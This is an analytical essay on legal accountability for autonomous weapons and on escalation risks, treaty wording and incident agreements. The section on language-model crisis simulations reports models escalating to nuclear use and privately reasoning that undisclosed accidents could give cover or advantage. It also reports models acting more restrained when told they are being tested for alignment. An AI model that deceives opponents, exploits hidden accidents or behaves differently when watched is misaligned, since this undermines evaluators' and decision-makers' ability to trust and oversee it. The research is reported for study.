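Under the general rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001, a state is responsible when its conduct breaks one of its international obligations. Whatever its armed forces do counts as its conduct, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 2 September 2026 that this principle was not in dispute, though it objected to much of the expert group's text on accountability. It doesn't matter whether the munition "decided" anything, because soldiers launched it. Digital Watch records that the expert group accepted in 2022 that the state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons.

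These general rules do not require proof that anyone intended harm, but intent or care can still matter if the obligation depends on it. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected. An army that did so has kept this rule, even if nine people are dead. Many lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the ban on attacking protected people and vehicles, although the rule that armies must respect and protect ambulances sounds absolute. Israel told the expert group that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information reasonably available before an attack, and that the unexpected often happens in battle.

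In 2004 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission applied the duty of precaution to a comparable error. Eritrean aircraft had attacked the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia in June 1998, but two of the four sorties hit a neighbourhood with a school. The commission did not find that Eritrea had attacked civilians deliberately, but it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It took into account the crews' inexperience and Eritrea's failure to act afterwards to prevent another such error. In the ambulance case, a similar commission would ask why nobody had tested the software on convoys or dirt roads. If the army had no good answer, the state would probably be responsible even though nobody foresaw the error.

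### The commander and the operator

Criminal liability depends much more on what a person was thinking. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack at ambulances carrying the protective emblem is a war crime. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as close to certainty. The commander meant to destroy tanks and had no reason to think that ambulances would be hit, so the attack on the ambulances was not a war crime under the statute.

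A small risk that one munition will attack civilians can become a near-certainty when a commander launches many. Suppose each munition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, and the commander launches 5,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99 per cent. The commander then knows that a civilian vehicle will almost certainly be hit, but still has not directed an attack at one. Prosecutors would have to charge the separate crime of launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The expected five wrong strikes, in a campaign against an armoured division, might not meet that test.

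Other courts can apply a lower standard. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National military law often punishes simple negligence. These rules matter because the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye are not members of the Rome Statute.

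Under Article 28 of the statute, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This command responsibility applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Human Rights Watch made this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), and it is correct as a reading of the statute.

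The result could change if the munition sent back a picture showing the red crosses, and the operator recognised them and let the attack continue. That would be a crime, and the commander might then be liable under Article 28. An operator who glanced at a label reading "tank, 97 per cent" and trusted it would be careless at most. Chile told the expert group that automation bias cannot by itself settle who is responsible in a particular case.

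Unintended strikes with ordinary weapons can already go without criminal punishment, and autonomous weapons may make such strikes more common. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for another building after some of the aircraft's electronic systems failed. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital.

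### The engineer and the reviewing official

The engineer trained the software months earlier and knew nothing about the road or the convoy. A prosecutor would find it even harder to prove the engineer's intent than the commander's, so the victims' families would probably have to sue the company. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects contractors that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about. Human Rights Watch cites such immunities as a reason to expect few successful claims. But this immunity may not fit learned software well. The Pentagon can specify how accurate a recogniser must be, but nobody writes specifications for its weights, and a judge might decide that "95 per cent accurate" is not precise enough to protect the company.

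IHLYI, a humanitarian-law group, pointed out to the expert group that the "private sector" includes individuals who design, program and test weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted states to consider these individuals' responsibility where their conduct meets the legal standard, and to make it easier for victims to claim compensation in civil courts.

The reviewing official had 3,000 test flights without an error, but none of them involved a convoy on a dirt road. If the official had approved the weapon only for paved roads, the commander ignored that limit and would deserve most of the blame. If the official had approved it for all roads, the commander was entitled to rely on that, and the official should have noticed what the tests left out. Either way, the official's own government would normally treat a poor review as a disciplinary matter.

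### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that people can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered whether the programmers, the commanders or the machine could be held responsible for a killing by a highly autonomous weapon. He argued that programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, and that in any case a system that makes its own choices will sometimes make ones they did not predict. He thought it unfair to blame commanders for choices they could not control, and pointless to punish the machine because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion after finding legal obstacles to both criminal trials and civil claims.

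The usual reply is that people are responsible for the decision to use the weapon. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, argued in 2013 that a person can be responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions without controlling the particular engagement. A commander who doesn't know how a munition behaves around convoys can decline to launch it. Bangladesh took this position in the expert group. It accepted that commanders, programmers and manufacturers should not be automatically liable, but said that "autonomy must never become a legal shield".

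This reply works well when people knew the weapon's limits or could easily have learned them. If the test report had contained the words "not tested on convoys" and the commander had launched anyway, it would be fair to blame the commander. It works less well when several people were each slightly careless. In the ambulance case, the testers left out dirt roads, the official didn't ask about them, the commander didn't read the test report, and the operator trusted the label. Perhaps none of these lapses deserves serious punishment, although together they led to nine deaths.

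The reply implies that nobody is to blame if everyone took reasonable care. This is less strange than Sparrow's argument suggests, since most people accept that a bridge collapse was an accident if no engineer could have detected the flaw that caused it. Sparrow's argument also assumes a machine whose choices are really its own. A headquarters agent that plans its own way to complete a task fits that description better than a munition that mistakes dust for tanks, which is closer to a faulty tool.

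But a fair decision to blame nobody does not help the families of the nine people who died. It also gives armies a reason to avoid learning about their weapons' faults, because people who knew less are easier to excuse. A "should have known" standard reduces this incentive, but a court can apply it only by establishing what a careful army would have discovered.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the expert group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. This is true of blame, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could not influence, but states can still pay compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled. Castellanos-Jankiewicz focuses on cases where control has already failed, and argues that new rules have to reach beyond individual human intent. Elke Schwarz (2026),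 in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would start with earlier decisions. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of what would make a weapon legally compliant. By that standard, the ministers who bought the munition would bear more responsibility than the operator who had a few seconds to look at a label.

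### Whether the strike breaches a treaty

Suppose both countries had joined a treaty on autonomous weapons before the war. Whether the strike on the ambulances breached it would depend on how the negotiators worded the obligation. A duty of result requires a state to achieve an outcome: "Members' autonomous weapons must not attack ambulances." A duty of care requires it to make a proper effort: "Members must take all feasible measures to prevent their autonomous weapons from attacking ambulances."

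| What happened | Duty of result | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| The army tested thoroughly, and the fault was still unknown | Breach | No breach |
| The army left dirt roads out of its tests | Breach | Breach if a careful army would have included them |
| The army attacked the ambulances deliberately and blamed the software | Breach, but the state may hide how serious it was | Breach, but hard to prove |

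A duty of result makes the dispute much simpler because nobody has to judge the quality of the tests. It also means an army that uses thousands of these weapons will almost certainly breach the treaty at some point. Governments may refuse to accept that, or leave the treaty after their first accident. Negotiators could reduce the problem by giving different breaches different consequences. Under the general law of treaties, members can suspend or end a treaty in response to a "material" (serious) breach. The treaty could specify that a single unintended strike requires compensation and an investigation but is not material.

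The expert group argued about a similar distinction when it discussed a draft paragraph requiring states to "ensure" individual accountability. Canada objected that this could be read as a duty to guarantee a particular outcome, and proposed that states "take measures to ensure" it, which the United Kingdom called sensible. Canada was right about trials, since no government with independent courts can promise a conviction. The reasoning is weaker for the weapons themselves, because a government can decide not to launch a munition if it cannot promise how it will behave.

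Even under a duty of result, a state might plead that a software error was force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to keep its obligation. The International Law Commission's rules exclude this excuse if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had assumed the risk of it. A state has arguably assumed the risk if its army sends learned software down a kind of road on which nobody has tested it. A treaty could remove the doubt by ruling out force majeure for faults in a member's own weapons.

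### When a state blames the software for a deliberate attack

A government could use a weapon that sometimes mistakes ambulances for tanks to attack ambulances deliberately. It could launch the munitions when it knows that only ambulances are on the road, then express regret and promise to correct the fault. This would still breach a duty of result, though the government might escape sanctions and its officers might escape trial. If the government owed only a duty of care, it could cite its 3,000 successful test flights and deny any breach. The other side would have to disprove that account, and the accused army would hold most of the evidence.

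Repeated strikes make the army's claim of error harder to believe. Suppose one in twenty civilian vehicles in the area is an ambulance, and the army reports five mistaken strikes, all on ambulances. If the fault affected civilian vehicles at random, the chance of this would be (1/20)^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. The fault might instead affect only ambulances, perhaps because they travel in convoys, but then the army would have had good reason to notice it after one or two strikes. If it kept sending the munitions to the same roads, it could no longer call the later strikes unforeseen. The commander's position under criminal law would also change, because someone who knows that a munition attacks ambulances and sends it to a road full of them is close to intending the result.

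A treaty could also require a state that blames its software to demonstrate the fault. If the munition's weights were fixed, engineers can run the same version on the sensor data from the flight and check whether it labels the ambulances as tanks again. If it labels them correctly, the explanation is probably false. The munition destroys itself on impact, so the army would need to have received the data during the flight and kept it. A government could build in a hidden trigger beforehand that produces the error on demand, but that takes more planning than lying to the press, and more people would know about it. Refusing to demonstrate the fault could count against the state, just as withholding an attack record would.

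### Paying without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, because such weapons could commit them without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. In some areas, such as the use of explosives, the person responsible has to pay even after taking every precaution, and Crootof proposes a similar rule for states. Under that rule, the families of the nine victims would not have to prove what the engineer, the official or the commander knew.

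International law already makes states pay for some accidents whether or not anyone was careless. Under the 1972 convention on liability for space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage it causes if it falls to earth. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for.

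Liability would also give governments a financial reason to test weapons, because they would avoid paying compensation for each wrongful strike they prevented. Suppose a type of munition would otherwise make ten wrongful strikes during its service, each costing the state four million dollars in compensation. Better tests that halved the number of wrongful strikes would save twenty million dollars, so they would be worth buying if they cost less than that.

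The proposal covers only serious violations of humanitarian law, so it might not cover mistakes like the one in the ambulance case if a reasonable mistake does not violate that law. Crootof later proposed (2022) that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. That would help far more victims, but governments are less likely to agree to it because it would cost them more and apply to every kind of weapon.

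Victims would also need somewhere to bring claims. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that a state is immune from claims in another country's courts over what its armed forces did during a war, even for serious violations. A treaty would therefore need its own claims commission, or a rule that governments settle claims between themselves. States sometimes pay without accepting legal liability. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars. Those families waited almost eight years, so a treaty should also set a deadline. Compensation would have to come in addition to criminal trials, because a rich state might otherwise treat payments for civilian deaths as a routine expense.

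### What Part V requires

The GGE on LAWS deals with accountability in Part V of the December draft of its rolling text, which starts from the principle that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. They must also take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and ensure they have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve them.

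Few delegations objected to the principle about machines, which is not surprising, since it excludes only the munition from responsibility. It does not help decide whether the engineer, the official, the commander or the operator should answer for the act. The next sentence in the draft adds that responsibility should be considered across the weapon's entire life cycle, which brings in the people who built and approved it. The United States wanted to delete that sentence as unclear, while Pakistan considered it particularly important. The sentence is vague, but without it the draft paragraph would offer less support for examining what happened before the launch. Chile supported the principle but did not want it read as making individuals liable without proof of the required state of mind.

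States disagreed more sharply about whether they "must" or only "should" ensure individual accountability. Türkiye preferred "should" and offered "must uphold" as a compromise. It accepted that individuals are criminally responsible for international crimes, but considered it unsettled how this applies when a system selects and engages a target without human intervention. In den Bosch replied that this difficulty was why the text also called for traceability, predictability and reliability. China also supported "should" and argued that avoiding "must" does not necessarily weaken a text's authority. Norway rejected "should" because it thought the whole purpose of the paragraph was to avoid an accountability gap when machines take over tasks from people. Türkiye's doubt about the law on individual crimes is reasonable, but it is also a good reason to settle the question in a treaty.

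States disagreed most directly over the duty to investigate. Russia wanted to delete it as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States said the draft turned a good practice into an obligation, and India also said the duty did not come from existing humanitarian law. Ukraine and Pakistan disagreed, saying customary law already requires states to investigate serious violations. Pakistan added that the word "internal" leaves each state free to choose its own procedure. Belgium was willing to add "in accordance with international law" if the paragraph kept "must".

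In den Bosch shortened the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

In the ambulance case, an internal investigation would do little for the other country, because the army could find an unforeseeable error and keep the report secret. A stronger rule would require the army to tell the other members within a fixed time which weapon was involved, whether it had found a fault and whether it had stopped using that version of the software. That would also set a date after which the army could not claim to be unaware of the fault.

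The draft also requires investigations only for incidents that may involve violations of the law. Suppose that a month before the strike, one of the munitions had dived on some abandoned farm trucks and hurt nobody. The army might have seen no possible violation and so no duty to investigate, although that flight would have revealed the fault that later killed nine people. Civil aviation authorities investigate serious near misses because they can reveal faults before anyone is killed. A treaty could also require an investigation whenever an autonomous weapon attacks something its users did not intend it to attack, whether or not anyone is hurt.

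## Unintended escalation and agreements to contain incidents

An investigation takes weeks, but a government that has just lost a ship may decide within hours whether to hit back, and its automated weapons may already have done so. Escalation is a rise in the level of violence, such as from a standoff to shooting or from a skirmish to a war. A weapon that acts outside its intended scope can cause escalation, but so can two opposing weapons that both work as designed.

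### An exchange that nobody ordered

Suppose a northern and a southern navy patrol a disputed strait, each with one crewed ship and twelve armed drone boats. The northern boats guard their ship by aiming a targeting radar at anything that approaches it fast, and they fire only if someone fires at them. The southern boats treat a targeting radar at close range as the start of an attack and fire at its source, because a boat that waits may not survive to shoot.

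| Time | What happens | Rule in the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A wave pushes a southern boat towards the northern ship | None |
| 0.5 seconds | The northern boats aim their targeting radars at it | Track anything that approaches fast |
| 1 second | The southern boat fires at the nearest radar | Treat a targeting radar at close range as an attack |
| 2 seconds | All the northern boats fire | Return fire together |
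| 3 seconds | The other southern boats fire | Return fire together |
| 12 seconds | A northern officer finishes reading the first alert | None |

Nobody ordered an attack, and every boat followed its rules. Each navy's own tests would have given the results it wanted, because the fault appears only when the two navies' boats interact. An army can test its own munitions together, such as the two that raised each other's confidence about a tractor, but these navies can't do the same because neither has the other's software.

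In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe this danger for opposing swarms that operate close together in a crisis. The software would have to react to signs of an attack in a split second, and it could start shooting because it mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. They argue that armed forces cannot test or train for such encounters beforehand, which is a little too strong. The northern navy could have simulated its boats against many guesses about the southern rules, and some runs would probably have shown that aiming a radar is risky, but the navy could not have known which guess was right.

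A harmless case from 2011, which Altmann and Sauer also cite, shows how two automated systems can escalate by reacting to each other. Two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices, and the price of an out-of-print biology textbook rose to 23.7 million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the programs' rules from the daily prices. One program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, which would take a 100-dollar book to 23.7 million dollars in 52 rounds. Neither rule would have caused this runaway increase against a seller with a fixed price.

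If one side answers each hostile act with *a* times as much force and the other with *b* times as much, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. A navy that sets its own *a* at 1.1 cannot tell which will happen without knowing *b*. If *b* is 0.8, the product is 0.88 and the exchange fades. If *b* is also 1.1, the product is 1.21, and after ten rounds the force is nearly seven times what it was. This is only a rough model, because real force is hard to measure in units and the step from aiming to firing is a sudden jump.

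### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators later found that a fund's program had been selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a rate tied to recent trading volume and without regard to price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures exchange's computers then halted trading for five seconds, and prices steadied.

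The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, even when none of the programs malfunctions. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war. Altmann and Sauer themselves point out that a stock market has an authority that can stop every trader at once, and that no such authority exists above states. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of that day's trades, but an attack that sinks a ship can't be reversed. And low prices attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas losses in battle give people a reason to retaliate.

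Other differences make the military case less alarming. Opposing drone boats would rarely meet, whereas trading programs interact millions of times a day. The boats would also run out of ammunition, so the exchange of fire in the strait might end within a minute.

Whether it became a war would then usually depend on people. Altmann and Sauer recount that during the Cold War, early-warning systems once mistook sunlight on clouds for a nuclear attack, and someone once fed a training tape into the system by accident. Staff had time to double-check, because even a missile from a submarine took ten minutes or more to arrive. Leaders on either side of the strait might have hours, but they would not know what had happened. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the American think tank, argues that autonomy makes such incidents harder to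 interpret. If an autonomous boat fires, the other government cannot tell whether the leaders who deployed it meant it to. Human crews create the same uncertainty, but they can understand an instruction such as "defend our waters, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous boat can only apply its rules.

Leaders who want to stop fighting may also be unable to recall boats that have lost radio contact. A similar problem arose in January 1815, when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier.

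### Crisis simulations with language models

Staff who advise leaders in such a crisis may use language models, so researchers have tested how the models act when they play the leaders. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each game had eight model-run countries that chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war, over 14 simulated days. Every model escalated at first, and the timing followed no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

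Developers have since replaced those models several times. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose a real one, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use) in 95 per cent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent lowered its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

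One model, GPT-5.2, behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it rarely used nuclear weapons and always lost. In games with a time limit it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Still, a tester who had run only open-ended games would have concluded that the model was restrained.

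Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme than the player had chosen. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Repeated small risks would produce about that rate. If a game contains 20 such actions and each has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

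All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a larger campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. A player who stops one step below all-out war leaves no room for error, and the same would apply to a real government that trusted its weapons to do exactly what it ordered.

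Players seldom saw a need to clear up their own accidents. In one game, Claude privately reasoned that an accident the opponent did not know about might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". In another, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it could use this to its advantage.

### What the games can show about real command systems

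*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a second large study, had less alarming results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying which country had to decide, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, although most threatened to use them much more often.

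Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because one study counted answers and the other counted whole games. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest. The player who chose the more forceful action in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a concession was usually a losing move. The absence of concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming", is therefore partly a result of the rules. A real government that backs down may save a trading relationship or its capital city, and the game gave no points for either.

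The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, repeating the question was enough to move a model between nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose words partly at random, and an army could change that setting. The answers also varied by country, with the models choosing a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect real differences between the countries' policies, and the study had no human answers to compare with.

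Models may also behave differently because a game looks like a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on the answers of 12 models afterward. A military tester who tells a model the purpose of a test may therefore measure restraint that the model won't show in real use.

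These results don't show how often a real headquarters would escalate, because a real system would have its own instructions and documents, and officers would read its advice before anyone acted. Games are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's advice, such as deadlines. An army could also run a planned system through the same crisis many times to see how much its answers vary. The games provide almost no evidence about the drone boats, whose software would apply simple rules or a small trained network within a fraction of a second. The evidence about exchanges at that speed is still mostly reasoning and comparisons with markets.

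### The Incidents at Sea agreement

The American and Soviet navies had a similar problem in the 1960s. Their ships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other in mock attacks. In May 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A captain on either side could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

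The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, at the same Moscow summit as SALT I. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and set out signals for announcing dangerous manoeuvres and exercises with submarines. It did not limit how many ships either side could have. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, away from the press.

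CNAS describes the agreement as a perceived success in reducing the risk of accidental escalation, and the yearly number of serious incidents fell. The agreement worked best against risks that both navies wanted to avoid. It did not stop the Soviet government from having its ships bump two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988, in a dispute over whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet waters.

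Measures like these are called confidence-building measures. They lower the risk of misunderstanding without taking weapons away, and they are easier to check than most rules in an arms control treaty on software. A captain a few hundred metres away can see whether a ship has kept its distance without knowing who or what is steering it.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement, which need not be legally binding, could include rules of conduct, markings that identify autonomous systems, areas where those systems may not operate, and a hotline. Each measure helps only if the other side has reason to believe what it sees or hears.

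Rules of conduct need the least trust because each side can see whether the other's boats obey them. One possible rule is that autonomous systems never fire first. If both navies in the strait had adopted it, the southern boat would not have fired in response to a radar beam. More generally, both could agree to program every automatic response to be weaker than the act it responds to. Both *a* and *b* would then be below 1, and so would their product. Each navy could test this on its own boats without seeing the other's software, which avoids much of the difficulty of encounters that nobody can rehearse. The rule can still fail if a sensor registers the first act as stronger than it was, for example by classifying a flare as a missile.

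Past encounters are some evidence that the boats follow the rules, but only in conditions like those they have already met, and the owner can install new software overnight. A navy may also have a strong reason to break a rule. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War. The older law on capturing merchant ships effectively required a submarine to surface before attacking, which exposed it to being sunk by even a lightly armed ship, and navies abandoned the rule. A promise not to fire first is similarly hard to believe from a crewed ship facing a hundred fast drones. It is much easier to believe from a cheap uncrewed boat, because its owner can afford to lose it.

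The navies could also copy the stock exchange's five-second pause by having their boats stop firing after ten seconds unless a person ordered them to continue. The side that stopped first would take some extra losses, but both sides would see the firing slow down, and officers would have time to look at the situation. Requiring a person to authorise more attacks after a set number would have some of the same effect, even if only one side did it.

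Markings are harder to believe. A navy could mark its autonomous boats with lights, paint or a radio signal so that others know a warning may get no reply. But nothing in the software ensures that a marking is true. A navy could mark a piloted boat as autonomous to frighten others away or prepare an excuse, and could leave an autonomous boat unmarked to avoid special rules. Many systems also switch between modes, so an accurate marking could soon become wrong. CNAS acknowledges that markings would need strong incentives for honesty, and that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal. A marking would be more credible if it put the navy at a disadvantage, for instance if marked boats had to stay five kilometres from foreign ships.

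Closed areas are easier to check if the rule is simple. An observer can see a drone boat in a forbidden zone but cannot see whether software is choosing its targets. States would therefore have to close the zone to all armed boats without crews, including remotely piloted ones. They would also have to agree on where the zone is, but the most dangerous places tend to be where they dispute the border. A government may fear that withdrawing its boats would look like giving up its claim. CNAS expects such zones to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have rules for keeping their forces apart.

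Agreements from 1996 and 2005 discouraged the use of firearms on the border between India and China. They did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but soldiers mostly fought without guns, which CNAS thinks probably reduced the number of deaths. Soldiers could follow the rule during a brawl because it was easy to understand and each side could see at once whether the other was keeping it.

Altmann and Sauer considered a broader agreement, in which leading military powers would limit encounters between swarms and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They thought it unlikely because states would have to give up too much military capability. States would give up much less by closing one strait to swarms than by limiting swarms everywhere.

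### Saying that an act was unintended

Suppose the southern government calls the northern one and says that the first shot was an accident. A government that had attacked deliberately might say the same thing to delay a response. The message is useful only if governments are more likely to send it after an accident than after a deliberate attack.

Suppose the northern government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and that any government that had an accident would say so. If every deliberate attacker would also claim an accident, the chance of an accident stays at 50 per cent after the call. If only one deliberate attacker in four would claim an accident, the chance rises to 80 per cent, or 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25).

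The agreement can discourage false reports of accidents by attaching duties to every report. A government that reports an accident might have to bring all its boats of that type into port for a week, where the other side's satellites could count them, and hand over the sensor record of the first shot. An attacker would then lose the chance to follow up the strike. These duties would also burden an honest government, and it might stay silent if an admission could later support a claim for compensation. States could reduce the fear of such claims by agreeing that the first report is not an admission of legal responsibility.

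On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile at Pakistan, another nuclear power. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. India did not publicly acknowledge the accident for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. India's explanation was plausible mainly because it had fired a single unarmed missile and nothing followed, whereas twelve drone boats firing together would look much more like an attack.

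A call also takes minutes, so it could not have stopped the first exchange in the strait. It could prevent a second if the two navies were still close together and their leaders were deciding whether to send reinforcements. The hotline might be more useful before a patrol. CNAS suggests that militaries tell each other in advance when autonomous systems will enter a disputed area, and answer questions about how the systems will behave. If the southern navy had been warned that northern boats aim their radars at anything fast, it could have changed its rules.

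### The United States and China

The United States and China already had agreements to contain incidents before they began discussing military AI. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks between their militaries on safety at sea, and a 2014 memorandum laid down rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. CNAS reports that incidents have continued anyway. Communication channels have also gone unused when they were needed, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and used the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as an example.

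In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, all except Israel and North Korea. The American and Chinese promises are fairly easy to believe because few leaders want a machine to make that decision for them, though the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. The promises don't cover conventional weapons. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms of these could threaten nuclear missiles or the antennas that carry orders to them, so a person might face a nuclear decision because of what machines had done.

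The two governments went further during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports the channel and the military talks.

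The announcement does not define an AI incident, so it is unclear whether a clash between drone boats falls under the new channel or the military memorandum. The channel seems better suited to civilian accidents. If the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected American intelligence, and a prompt explanation would have been valuable. For a clash at sea, officers who already know each other would probably be more useful than AI policy officials.

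Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Udinmwen describes a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

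A rule requiring human involvement in all military decisions could affect the guns that defend ships against missiles, which both navies use and which may have to fire within seconds. A rule covering only major strikes would leave out the exchange in the strait. And if setting a boat's rules before a patrol counts as involvement, people were involved in that exchange from the beginning. A short written text specifying which decisions a person must make, and when, would be more useful than a broader promise that each government can describe differently.

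### The Paris Call

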